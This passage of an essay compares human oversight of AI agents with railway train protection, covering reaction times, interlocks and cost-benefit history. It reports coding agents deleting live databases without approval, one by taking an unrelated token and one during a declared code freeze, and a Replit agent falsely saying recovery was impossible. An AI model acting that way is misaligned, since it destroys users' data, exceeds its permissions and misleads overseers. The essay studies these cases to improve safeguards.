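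A supervisor needs to know the work to catch a plausible-looking fault, and may lose that knowledge after they stop doing the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial automation in 1983. Machines take over the routine work that keeps operators in practice, but operators must still handle the rare emergencies that demand the most skill. She called this an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared to step in as the machines become more capable.

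Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that the damage could spread to the agents. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour work that is easy to approve without reading. They present this as a risk, not as something they have observed. Passi co-wrote this paper and the studies based on developer interviews and laboratory fieldwork, so agreement among the three is weaker support than it would be from separate teams.

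Fairly good evidence suggests that skill helps people review code. In the experiment with silent defects, Python beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. But in the ship simulator, navigators did no better than video gamers, perhaps because the navigators had too little time to use what they knew.

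There is less evidence that supervising agents erodes skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking long use of AI to weaker critical thinking, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from reviewing an agent's work. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agents and the share of silent defects that people fixed. Each participant attended only one session, so the study could not detect a gradual loss of skill. A better test would follow the same reviewers for months and measure their catch rates as they handed over more of their work to agents.

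Frequent users of agents were no better or worse than others at finding defects. This counts against the most optimistic reply to Bainbridge, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorize.

The paper proposes designing oversight around what the overseer needs. Reviewers would record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, and would regularly do some of the work without AI. Employers would plant known errors to see who catches them, choose reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work, and drop targets that reward volume. The paper does not test these measures, but other experiments provide evidence on some of them. The rise from 28% to 51% after participants saw their results suggests that reviewers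 can learn from planted errors if they find out which ones they missed. In flight simulators, handing a task back to people from time to time improved their monitoring, which gives some support to regularly working without AI.

Such measures have drawbacks, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Tracking how quickly people approve work is a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know about it can evade it by waiting before they click. Users may also dislike systems that make them think harder.

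Better displays might achieve as much with less trouble. Hossain and colleagues found that fuller permission prompts helped people tell unsafe requests from safe ones. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but they doubt that any display can make up for tiredness or missing expertise. They also reject the view that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary, and the AISI incident supports them on this. The institute had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training.

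### Five types of fault

The ratings below apply to people who review or supervise agents' work. "Untested" means none of these studies measured how often people catch the fault, so people may catch it more or less often than they catch silent defects.

| Fault | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visible error | Usually caught | Participants readily dealt with failed checks, but could not hand over the program until it passed (Dissanayake and colleagues) |
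| Plausible but wrong result | Sometimes caught | Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, and between 8% and 75% depending on the task (Dissanayake and colleagues) |
| Slow drift | Untested | Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of 95 runs, all of which failed (Wang and colleagues) |
| Fault spread across agents | Untested | Reviews by other agents did not reliably make teams as safe as single agents (Srinivasan and colleagues) |
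| Deliberate concealment | Untested | One maintainer refused malicious code, and nobody knows how many such attempts succeed (AISI) |

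## Whether a person can stop a failure in time

A supervisor who notices a failure still has to stop it before it does harm. If every time runs from the moment the failure begins, the condition is

N + U + A + S < H

N is the time until the person notices that something is wrong, U is the time they need to understand it, A is the time they need to choose and carry out a response, and S is the time the system takes to stop. H is the time until harm.

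### What lengthens each delay

N depends mainly on where the person's attention is. In the drone experiment, drones whose needs went unnoticed waited more than four minutes on average. Someone looking at the right screen may also be thinking about something else. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites studies in which people's minds wandered between 24% and 60% of the time. If nobody is attending to a failure, even a slow one can go unnoticed until it is too late to stop. The paper describes the crash of an Eastern Airlines jet in clear weather, in which the crew were concentrating on a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

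U grows because a person returning from another agent has to recall what this one was meant to do before they can tell whether a deletion is a mistake or part of the job.

A includes the time lost to wrong responses. In a 1968 study of autopilot failures by Vreuls and others, some pilots misidentified which axis of the aircraft's motion had failed, some disengaged the wrong one, and some switched off the whole autopilot. A supervisor with 20 sessions open could likewise stop the wrong agent, or stop all 20 to be safe and interrupt 19 that were working properly.

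S is long for a train and usually short for an agent, because software can withhold the agent's next command. But a request the agent has already sent to another company's computers continues after the agent stops, and a program it started in the background may too.

Suppose the monitor in the invented shift looks at each of the 20 agents in turn for ten seconds. A full round takes 200 seconds, so the monitor next looks at a failing agent between 0 and 200 seconds after the failure begins, or 100 seconds on average. If the monitor then needs 60 seconds to understand the failure and five to act, and the agent takes one second to stop, the agent stops an average of 166 seconds after the failure begins.

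| Time until harm | Chance of stopping the failure in time |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0% |
| 2 minutes | 27% |
| 3 minutes | 57% |
| 4 minutes | 87% |
| 5 minutes | 100% |

If harm comes after exactly 166 seconds, the monitor is too late half the time, so an employer can't use averages to judge whether the condition is met. The table's figures are also optimistic, because they assume the monitor recognizes every failure at the first look and is never busy with another.

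The more agents one person supervises, the longer it takes to check them all. Richard and colleagues warn that when agents delegate to one another, the faster pace can also shorten the time until harm.

### Taking back control

Psychologists call the difficulty of stepping in after automation fails the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris demonstrated it in 1995 using a navigation task in which people made decisions with help from an expert system, a program built on specialists' rules. After the system failed, slower decisions were associated with a poorer understanding of the situation. People's understanding depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had begun passively taking in information instead of actively working out what to do. Endsley and Kaber found in *Level of automation effects on performance,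 situation awareness and workload* (1999) that people recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the task for them.

An experiment in simulated air traffic control supports this. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students looked for aircraft that would pass too close to each other. For half the students, the automation resolved each conflict by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to act. The automation failed on the same six of 30 conflicts in both groups, two in each half-hour session.

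The students who had been making the decisions themselves resolved the missed conflicts faster. The response time covers noticing, understanding and acting, so the result doesn't show which of these the fuller automation slowed. Students also resolved fewer missed conflicts when they reported a heavier workload or more fatigue than usual for them.

Students resolved more conflicts when they reported higher trust than usual, although an earlier study by some of the same researchers had linked rising trust to slower responses. Employers therefore can't yet rely on such reports to decide when a supervisor needs help. The experiment was also easier than most supervision because the automation failed about every 15 minutes and the students had practised the task by hand shortly before.

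Automation can help a person notice a failure sooner. In 1977 Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft with no visibility. The pilots detected failures faster in an axis the autopilot controlled than in one they were flying by hand, and they missed failures only in axes they were flying by hand. A person who isn't busy steering has more attention for watching. But automation can still slow their decision about what to do after they notice the failure.

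### A database lost between sessions

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which creates software from plain-language descriptions. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. By SaaStr's account, the agent ran the destructive commands after some database queries came back empty.

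Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. The warnings did not limit what the agent could do. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that the agent ran the commands without approval. The agent could reach the live data because development and live use shared one database, which Lemkin had not realized.

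Lemkin seems to have discovered the loss only when he came back. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which he wondered whether Replit had deleted the database "between my last session and now". If so, the time he took to notice (N) was by itself longer than the time until the harm was done (H), and reacting faster would not have saved the database. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin did not publish the full sequence of events, so nobody can put exact times on the case.

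Lemkin recovered the data with a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. The agent had told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but according to Replit's documentation, a rollback also reversed database changes. SaaStr says the agent's false claim nearly prevented the recovery. A person deciding whether it is too late to act therefore needs a more reliable source than the agent that did the damage.

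Replit responded by separating the development and live databases. Its documentation now says the agent's sessions use the development database, so the agent's changes don't directly alter live data. Replit also added a planning mode, which lets users discuss ideas without changing any code. SaaStr was less impressed by this mode because it did not seem to enforce a freeze.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

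On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental businesses. The founder gave a first-hand account a day later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that a credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

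The agent needed an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The agent then erased the live data with a single request, in nine seconds. Its instructions prohibited destructive actions unless the user asked for them, but Railway's system didn't require confirmation.

If Crane had been watching that session and had noticed the request within two seconds, seven seconds would have remained to read it, recognize that a string of letters and digits stood for the live data, and respond. Stopping the agent probably still wouldn't have helped, because Railway had already received the request. A monitor would have had a better chance earlier, when the agent searched an unrelated file for a token, but Crane doesn't say how long before the deletion that was.

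Crane reacted quickly, alerting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had already taken effect. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, explains that the company waited 48 hours before erasing a volume someone had deleted through its website, and let them undo the deletion during that time. The same instruction took effect at once when a program sent it through the API, the interface for software. If the API had had the website's delay, Crane would have had more than 47 hours left to undo the deletion.

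Railway knew about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on its support forum, an employee explained it to a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API only after Crane's post.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been restricted. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the process of creating a token didn't make that choice obvious. Both agree that this token gave far more access than its purpose required.

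PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, because its newer backups were in the volume that the agent had deleted. For more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether the data could be recovered. On Saturday morning, before Railway had an answer, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had recovered the data by Monday 27 April. The recovery prevented permanent loss but came too late to prevent Saturday's disruption.

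### What a stopped system leaves behind

A safe state is a condition in which a system can be left without further harm. If stopping puts the system in a safe state, the supervisor can stop it first and investigate afterwards, which removes U from the sum. A mistaken stop then does little harm, so the supervisor can also act on weaker evidence.

A stopped train is usually safe if the signalling keeps other trains away. The train that was hit at Fort Totten had already stopped. A ship without power keeps moving with the wind and current and may drift aground near a coast, so its officers may need to keep the engines running while they work out what is wrong.

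The effect of stopping an agent depends on what it was doing. Suppose it is moving customer records to a new database and deleting each one from the old database. If a person stops it halfway, neither database is complete. If a person stops an agent after it charges a card but before it records the order, the customer has paid for something the shop has no record of. An agent that later repeats the task may charge the card again.

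PocketOS was in a similar state after it restored its old backup. Its newest customers were missing from the restored database, but Stripe, the payment company, kept billing them. Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to clear up.

The stopping time S should therefore run until the system reaches a safe state, even if the agent halts sooner. Database transactions can help, because they group several changes so that either all take effect or none do. A transaction in one company's database can't undo a payment at another company, so designers also need to mark points where an agent can safely pause.

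An orderly stop waits for the agent to reach a safe stopping point, so it takes longer than an immediate stop. Waiting may be right for a migration that is going wrong, but not for an agent that is leaking data. A supervisor needs both options and has to understand the failure well enough to choose between them.

### Giving the person more time

People can respond only so quickly, but designers can extend the time before harm occurs from seconds to days, for example by holding an action until somebody confirms it. On Railway's website, users can review a list of pending changes before any take effect.

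A support request from May 2026 concerns a database deletion that seems to have been stopped in time (danniel-porto (2026), in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). The user believed Railway's own agent had erased the database while investigating a crash. Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed the deletion as "Discarded", so it had never taken effect. The user did not confirm this.

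Another way is to carry out the action but keep it reversible. A delayed deletion, for example, makes data unavailable at once but still recoverable. Mistakes are then much easier for the supervisor to catch, because a broken service is far more noticeable than one dangerous command among hundreds. The supervisor can see what a command has done instead of having to predict its effect, as they would at a permission prompt. The service still fails until someone restores the data, so this protects against permanent loss better than against disruption.

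The delay has to be longer than the time people take to notice the mistake. The agent deleted PocketOS's data on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. Crane would have undone the deletion within minutes, but a company whose staff came back on Monday would have been too late. If an agent deletes records that a company opens only once a month, even a week may not be enough. The delay must also apply to every way of taking the action, including the ones that programs use.

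Backups can extend the deadline further, but they recover only what existed when someone made them. PocketOS's old backup lacked three months of bookings. A company also has to keep its backups where the agent can't delete them, and know that it can restore them.

None of this can recall a sent email or a leaked password, so any delay has to come before the data leaves. A mail system could hold each agent's messages for ten minutes. That would give the monitor who cycles through 20 agents every 200 seconds enough time to stop a bad message, if they recognized the problem.

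Delaying every action would make agents useless, so it makes sense to delay only those that are hard to undo. Suppose 24 of the 4,800 actions in the invented shift are hard to undo, and these include all 2.4 dangerous ones. If the system holds them for a day, the monitor can spend two minutes on each and review them all in one 48-minute sitting. One in ten would be dangerous, which should also make the monitor less likely to miss them. This still depends on software to recognize which actions are hard to undo.

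## How railways moved from warnings to automatic protection

Nobody can undo a train collision, so protection has to stop the train before it reaches the danger. For most of railway history, this depended on the driver seeing the signal and braking. Engineers have since added three kinds of equipment, which differ mainly in what happens when the driver does nothing, or presses a button but doesn't brake.

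### What each system does when the driver doesn't brake

Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) is the oldest of the three. A magnet between the rails, usually about 180 metres before a signal, triggers a sound in the cab. According to The Nightly's *Bedford train crash*, the driver hears a bell or chime if the signal is green and a horn if it is anything else. The driver must answer the horn by pressing a button, and a visual reminder then stays on. If the driver doesn't press the button in time, the emergency brake comes on.

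AWS therefore deals well with an unconscious driver, because the train starts braking at the first yellow signal, long before the red one. But once a driver has pressed the button, the train can pass the red signal at full speed. The horn also sounds the same for yellow and red, so a driver who hears it at one signal after another can't tell from it which one requires a stop.

The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) can brake a train whether or not the driver has pressed the button. At a signal fitted with TPWS, a transmitter triggers the emergency brake of any train that passes the signal at red. A pair of transmitters before the signal checks the train's speed. The first starts a timer of about one second on the train, and the train brakes if it reaches the other transmitter before the timer runs out. With the transmitters 20 metres apart, this brakes any train going faster than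 about 45 mph. TPWS cannot trigger the brake between these points or at signals that don't have it.

Automatic train protection (ATP) continuously supervises a train's speed. A computer on the train receives the distance to the next stopping point and the speed limits on the way, works out how fast the train can safely go, and brakes if the driver exceeds that speed. The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the standard form in Europe. Its US counterpart, positive train control (PTC), typically combines satellite positioning, a stored map of the track and radio messages about signals and switches.

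### The braking curve

ATP depends on a simple formula. A train travelling at speed v that slows at a steady rate a needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a train going twice as fast needs four times the distance to stop. A train travelling at 100 mph (44.7 metres per second), with ordinary brakes that slow it by 0.7 metres per second every second, needs 44.7² / (2 × 0.7), or about 1,430 metres. The same formula can be rearranged to give the highest speed from which the train can still stop at the signal, v = √(2ad), where a is the deceleration and d is the distance to the signal. The braking curve plots these speeds against distance.

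| Distance left to the red signal | Highest speed that still allows a stop |
|---|---|
| 1,430 metres | 100 mph |
| 1,000 metres | 84 mph |
| 500 metres | 59 mph |
| 180 metres | 36 mph |
| 100 metres | 26 mph |

The AWS horn at a red signal is no substitute for the one at the yellow before it. As the 180-metre row shows, ordinary braking can't stop this train before the red signal if it is going faster than 36 mph when that signal's horn sounds.

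A real system has to start braking earlier than the curve shows. If the brakes take three seconds to build up, a train at 100 mph travels another 134 metres first. On a 1 in 100 downhill slope, gravity reduces the braking rate to about 0.6 metres per second squared, and the braking distance grows to 1,660 metres. The computer therefore needs the gradient and the type of train as well as the position of the signal.

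The next table shows what happens if the driver of this train presses the AWS button but never brakes. The assumptions are that the TPWS speed check is 350 metres before the signal and that emergency braking slows the train by 1.2 metres per second every second.

| System | Approaching at 75 mph | Approaching at 100 mph |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Passes the signal at 75 mph | Passes the signal at 100 mph |
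| TPWS | Stops about 120 metres past the signal | Stops about 480 metres past the signal |
| ATP | Stops at the signal | Stops at the signal |

British signals usually have about 180 metres of clear track beyond them as a margin for error. If a driver makes a mistake at 75 mph, TPWS stops the train within that margin and nobody is hurt. At 100 mph it only reduces the speed of a possible collision, so some fast lines have an extra speed check earlier on the approach to the signal.

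### Why Britain turned down full protection in 1995

In December 1988, a collision near Clapham Junction in London killed 35 people. ATP could not have prevented it, because a wiring fault had kept the signal from turning red. The inquiry still recommended introducing ATP on the national network after trials, as Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems* recounts. British Rail, the state railway, ran pilot projects on the Great Western and Chiltern lines.

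ATP worked, but it was expensive. British Rail estimated in 1994 that fitting it across the whole network would cost about £759 million over 20 years, according to a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1996). British Rail expected it to save about 50 lives, at a cost that StrategicRisk puts at about £14 million per life. The usual figure for road safety spending was then about £700,000 per life saved, and even a generous figure for the railways was about £2 million.

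In March 1995 the transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, decided against ATP for the whole network. He explained in Hansard (1995) that accidents ATP would prevent accounted for about 3% of deaths and injuries on the railways, excluding trespassers and suicides, and that safety advisers thought other measures would save more lives for the money. The pilot schemes would continue, and new high-speed lines would have ATP as standard. British Rail and Railtrack, the company that had taken over the tracks, were also looking into what became TPWS, a cheaper device that would brake a train approaching a red signal too fast.

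### Southall and Ladbroke Grove

On 19 September 1997, an express from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall and hit a freight train crossing its path, killing seven people. The AWS in the driver's cab was out of order, so no horn sounded as the train approached two yellow signals, and the driver did not brake until the red one came into view. The train also carried equipment from the ATP pilot, which was switched off. According to Brightmine, the accident gave the operator the incentive to bring the pilot system into full use.

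The Southall crash is a reason to require working protection on trains as well as install it. The train had both a warning and an interlock on board, but the rules allowed it to run at full speed with neither working.

Two years later and a few miles away, on 5 October 1999, a commuter train leaving Paddington station passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and collided head-on with an express. The accident killed 31 people and injured more than 500, according to Wilson's *Taking control*, written for RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards body. This time AWS was working. The driver heard the horn at the yellow signals and at the red, pressed the button each time, and accelerated towards the express.

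The driver died, so nobody could ask what he had seen, but the inquiry thought he had probably believed he had permission to proceed. The horn could not correct that mistake, because it made the same sound for a yellow signal, which would have let him continue. The red signal, SN109, stood on a gantry among several others. A bridge and overhead wires partly blocked the view of it, and low sun was shining on its lenses. Other drivers had passed it at red eight times in the previous six years.

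TPWS would probably have prevented the collision. The train passed the signal at about 40 mph, and emergency braking would have stopped it in about 130 metres. The collision happened several hundred metres beyond the signal.

The government had already made TPWS compulsory in regulations that August, before Ladbroke Grove made the decision more urgent. Railtrack had expected TPWS to prevent about 65% of accidents caused by trains passing red signals, at about a fifth of the cost of ATP. A joint inquiry into both accidents had to consider whether this was enough. The Independent reported that lawyers for the victims and their families wanted ATP or ETCS, while the inquiry's own team recommended continuing with TPWS.

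The inquiry endorsed TPWS as an interim step in its March 2001 report. It also demanded a law requiring full ATP by 2008 on every route where trains exceed 160 km/h (100 mph), according to Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain*. That did not happen, and in 2009 only 4.2% of British track had ATP, according to figures in *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013). The share was 47% in France and at least 90% in Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, though countries may not all have counted the same kinds of equipment.

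### What happened to the risk in Britain

Engineers installed TPWS across the network in 2002 and 2003. Evans found that no further fatal accidents of the kind that ATP prevents had occurred by early 2012. Railway Gazette puts the reduction in risk from passing red signals, speeding and running into buffers at 60%, even though TPWS covers only about 40% of the network. TPWS achieved this because the railway installed it where a mistake was most likely to cause deaths, mainly at signals that protect junctions.

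Drivers still passed red signals 306 times in the year to March 2025, 6% more than the year before, according to RSSB. That is about once every 1.7 million kilometres, based on the amount of traffic Evans gives for the 2000s. The regulator, ORR, also reported the increase but found the number of high-risk events fairly stable. The count measures drivers' mistakes, and TPWS mostly acts after a mistake, so the count can rise while passengers remain as safe as before.

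On 19 June 2026, a train from Nottingham to London stopped unexpectedly near Elstow, south of Bedford. Railnews (2026) reported that a fault in its AWS equipment had put the brakes on. The signal behind it turned red, but according to the drivers' union, that signal had no TPWS. A train from Corby passed the signal at 58 mph, continued to accelerate, and braked about ten seconds before hitting the stationary train, according to White in *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire*. Its driver, Shaun Burton, died, and more than 160 passengers were hurt. It seems to be the first fatal collision of this kind on Britain's main lines since TPWS was installed.

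Turner (2026), in *RAIB says East Midlands train hit 76mph after Bedford Train Crash warning*, reports that the train accelerated to 76 mph after an AWS warning. Investigators have not yet established why. According to the Morning Star, the union Aslef said that TPWS on that stretch could have prevented the collision, and the reported speeds support this. At a constant deceleration a, the distance needed to slow from speed u to speed v is (u² − v²) / (2a). The train slowed from 76 mph to 49 mph in the last ten seconds before the impact, and 76² − 49² is 3,375, or about 58². The same braking over the same distance would therefore have stopped it from 58 mph. If the brakes had come on at the signal, the train would also have been slowing over the distance in which it instead accelerated.

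### Chatsworth and the American law

US accident investigators asked for automatic protection for almost 40 years before Congress required it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) first recommended it after a head-on collision killed four people at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, and repeated the advice after many later accidents. By its count, positive train control (PTC) could have prevented more than 150 of the accidents it investigated over the following half century. Those accidents killed more than 300 people. But the NTSB can only make recommendations. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) can make rules, but it had concluded that the cost of PTC far exceeded the benefits.

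In January 2005, a freight train at Graniteville, South Carolina, hit a parked train because a crew had left a switch in the wrong position. Nine people died, most of them from chlorine that escaped from a tank car. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and collided head-on with a freight train, killing 25 people. The commuter train's driver had been exchanging text messages, sent the last one 22 seconds before the collision, and never braked.

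Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act within weeks, and it became law on 16 October. It required PTC by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry regular passenger services or the most dangerous gases. The equipment had to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from speeding, entry into work zones, and movements through a switch left in the wrong position, as had happened at Graniteville.

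The railroads missed the deadline. PTC had to work across companies that run trains on one another's tracks, and it needed radio channels and thousands of roadside units that did not yet exist. Congress extended the deadline to 2018, with a further two years for railroads that had made enough progress. During the delay, two Amtrak trains that PTC would have slowed entered curves too fast. One entered a 50 mph curve in Philadelphia at 106 mph in May 2015, killing eight people. The other entered a 30 mph curve near DuPont, Washington, at almost 80 mph in December 2017, killing three.

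In December 2020, the FRA announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 miles of route that required it, which is less than half of the national network. In the next two years, two Amtrak accidents killed passengers. One train derailed on defective track in Montana in 2021, and another hit a truck at a level crossing in Missouri in 2022. PTC is not designed to prevent either kind of accident. Collisions like Chatsworth were rare even before PTC, so two years is too short to measure its effect, but the causes of these two accidents are consistent with PTC working.

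### The price of a life saved

Evans compares the costs and safety benefits of all three systems. The PTC figures come from the FRA, and the two British sets are Evans's estimates. The fourth row of the table is the net cost per death prevented. Serious injuries count as fractions of a death, and savings from avoided damage and disruption are subtracted from the cost.

| | British ATP | TPWS | US PTC |
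|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £482 million | £550 million | $13.2 billion |
| Safety benefits | £57 million | £99 million | $0.67 billion |
| Benefit for each £1 or $1 spent | 12p | 18p | 5 cents |
| Net cost per death prevented | £14 million | £11 million | $165 million |
| Official value of preventing a death | £0.78 million | £1.25 million | $6 million |

The columns use different years and different discounting methods, so they are only roughly comparable. Even so, the safety benefits of all three systems fell far short of their costs, and TPWS was much less cost-effective than Railtrack had hoped. This is because drivers miss so few signals that even a perfect device has little left to prevent.

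The roughly £750 million that ATP would have cost could in principle have saved 375 people instead of 50 if spent on other measures at £2 million per life. This is a serious objection, and dismissing it as putting a price on life does not answer it, because the other 325 lives matter too. The objection is weaker if nobody would have spent the money on those other measures.

The Labour politician Michael Meacher gave a better reply in July 1995, when Hansard records him saying that ATP on the busiest 30% of the network would cover 80% of passenger miles. If costs are proportional to the length of track and lives saved to passenger miles, the cost per life falls from £14 million to about £5 million. This is still above £2 million, and is probably an underestimate because the trains need equipment as well as the track. But it shows that the cost of protecting the whole network is a poor guide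 to whether to protect the worst places. The same reasoning later applied to TPWS.

Evans reports that when researchers asked the British public, people valued preventing a death on the railways about as highly as preventing one on the roads, even after Ladbroke Grove. This is evidence against the objection that people care more about deaths on trains, where passengers have no control. The accidents did not prove the forecast wrong either. Southall and Ladbroke Grove killed 38 people within five years of the decision, compared with an estimate of 50, but Evans found no comparable deaths from the time TPWS was completed until at least 2012, so over 20 years the estimate was not far off.

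British law, by contrast, encouraged companies to spend more on safety. Employers must reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable", which a judge in 1949 interpreted as requiring a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Evans points out that courts then had only compensation payments as a guide to the value of a life, and the miner's widow in that case received £984, or about £27,000 in 2009 money. The official value of a life has since risen to about 60 times that sum, but the wording of the legal test has stayed the same. A cautious company may therefore pay for measures that cost several times what they are officially worth.

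None of these systems passed the cost test, so something else must have led to their adoption. Accidents clearly set the timing. The Great Western Railway had used a cab warning since 1906, but British Railways began fitting AWS nationally only after a collision at Harrow killed 112 people in 1952. Yet an accident barely changes the cost comparison. Valued at $6 million each, the 25 deaths at Chatsworth come to $150 million, about 1% of the cost of PTC.

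An accident changes who has to defend the decision. Evans argues that once a device exists that would have prevented the deaths, the public may blame whoever chose not to install it, especially when the victims were blameless passengers. Britain and the US then both settled the matter by law, so officials no longer had to show that the benefits exceeded the costs. The FRA acknowledged this, writing that Congress had "in effect set its own value on PTC". Cost still influenced the result, since Britain chose a cheaper alternative to ATP that was ready to use, while the US law required the full system and took 12 years to carry out.

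### What automatic protection does not catch

Many accidents would still happen even with complete ATP. Evans lists 167 fatal collisions and derailments with known causes in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland from 1990 to 2010. Drivers passing red signals or speeding caused 84 of them, about half. The rest had causes such as signallers' mistakes, broken rails, faulty trains and objects on the line. An ATP computer compares the train's speed with a limit, so it does not respond to a landslip or a truck on a crossing unless another detector reports it.

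Automatic protection can also end before the most dangerous part of a line. On 24 July 2013, a Spanish express derailed on a curve just outside Santiago de Compostela, killing about 80 people. The train was going about 179 km/h, and the limit on the curve was 80. Sideways force grows with the square of speed, so the force on the train was about five times what it would have been at the limit. The driver had been on the phone to the train's conductor and had lost track of where he was.

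The train had just come off a new high-speed line with ETCS, but the ETCS coverage ended several kilometres before the curve. The railway had also switched off the ETCS equipment on this type of train because of technical problems. The older Spanish system still in use could stop a train at a red signal but did not check its speed at the curve. To slow from 200 km/h to 80 at an ordinary rate, a train needs to start braking about 1.9 kilometres ahead, and this depended entirely on the driver remembering to do it. Soon after the accident, the track authority installed beacons that brake a speeding train on the approach. The technology was old and cheap, so the gap had persisted because the designers had counted on the driver to slow the train.

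Automatic protection has another gap at low speeds. Trains sometimes have to enter track that another train already occupies, for example to join up with it or to pass a failed signal. In the US, they do so at "restricted speed", slowly enough to stop within half the distance the driver can see, and never above about 20 mph. PTC enforces the upper limit, but the driver has to judge what speed is slow enough to stop in time. In March 2024, a freight train moving under this rule in Lower Saucon Township, Pennsylvania, ran into the back of a stationary one. The wreckage blocked the next track, where a third train hit it.

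The braking curve is also accurate only if the wheels grip the rails. On 21 October 2024, two passenger trains collided near Talerddig in Wales, and a passenger died. RSSB notes that the line had ETCS and that the rails were slippery. One train slid past where it should have stopped and continued down the single track towards the other. A train that brakes at only a fifth of the expected rate needs five times the distance to stop. The computer cannot correct this by applying the brakes, because they are already on by the time it detects the slide.

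A driver can also undo the protection after it has worked. TPWS holds the brakes on for about a minute, and then the driver can release them. The driver is supposed to call the signaller first, but one who doesn't realize that the train has passed a red signal may blame the stop on a fault or a late response to AWS, and carry on towards the danger. RSSB's *Retrofitting In-Cab TPWS* describes a model of the risk from these "reset and continue" events, which analysts built in 2008 and have updated three times since. The model helps operators judge how much they would gain from newer cab equipment. An interlock that returns control after a fixed time depends on the person understanding by then why it acted.

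Wilson points out that TPWS is not fail-safe. A train brakes when it receives a transmission from the track, so a dead transmitter has the same effect as a green signal and gives no sign that protection is missing. Under ETCS, a train needs a valid permission to keep moving and stops when that permission runs out. This is safer but causes more unnecessary stops, which carry their own risk, as Elstow showed.

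The position of the train ahead is the hardest to check, because all of these systems take it from equipment outside the cab. Automatic speed control did not prevent the Fort Totten collision, because the track circuit had failed to detect the train ahead. Better braking calculations would not have helped, since the computer would still have calculated the braking curve for the wrong stopping point.

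## Which interlocks exist for AI agents, and when they must replace a person

An automatic train protection (ATP) computer can calculate whether a train is in danger from its speed, distance and braking rate. Few of an AI agent's dangerous actions can be defined that precisely, so companies have built several kinds of interlock for agents. These differ mainly in how much judgement they require at the moment of the action. Withholding a password requires none. Much more is needed to decide whether a user who said "clean up old branches" also meant the copies on the shared server.

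### Six kinds of interlock

The table starts with the interlocks that need the least judgement.

| Interlock | What it checks | What it does if the check fails | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access never given | Whether the agent holds the key | The request fails | "Use this, but only for that purpose" |
| Isolated environment | Whether the action stays inside a boundary | Nothing outside is reachable | Which outside contacts would be harmless |
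| Fixed prohibition | Whether the action is of a forbidden type | Refuses it, whatever the reason | Exceptions, and harmful acts nobody listed |
| Rate or spending limit | A running total | Refuses anything above the limit | Whether a particular payment is right |
| Automatic halt | Whether a monitor has raised a certain alarm | Stops the agent | Dangers the monitor doesn't detect |
| Action classifier | Whether the action looks dangerous and unauthorized | Blocks it, and the agent tries another way | The purpose of a long series of actions |

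The agent at PocketOS could delete the live data only because it found a token that allowed deletions. After a security breach in July 2026, OpenAI set out to reduce standing privileges, meaning access that stays open whether or not the current job needs it, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Withholding access works only for things the agent doesn't need. An agent that updates customer records needs permission to write to them, so it can also overwrite them with nonsense. Agents may also grant access themselves. In a case Anthropic describes, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the classifier detected the mismatch.

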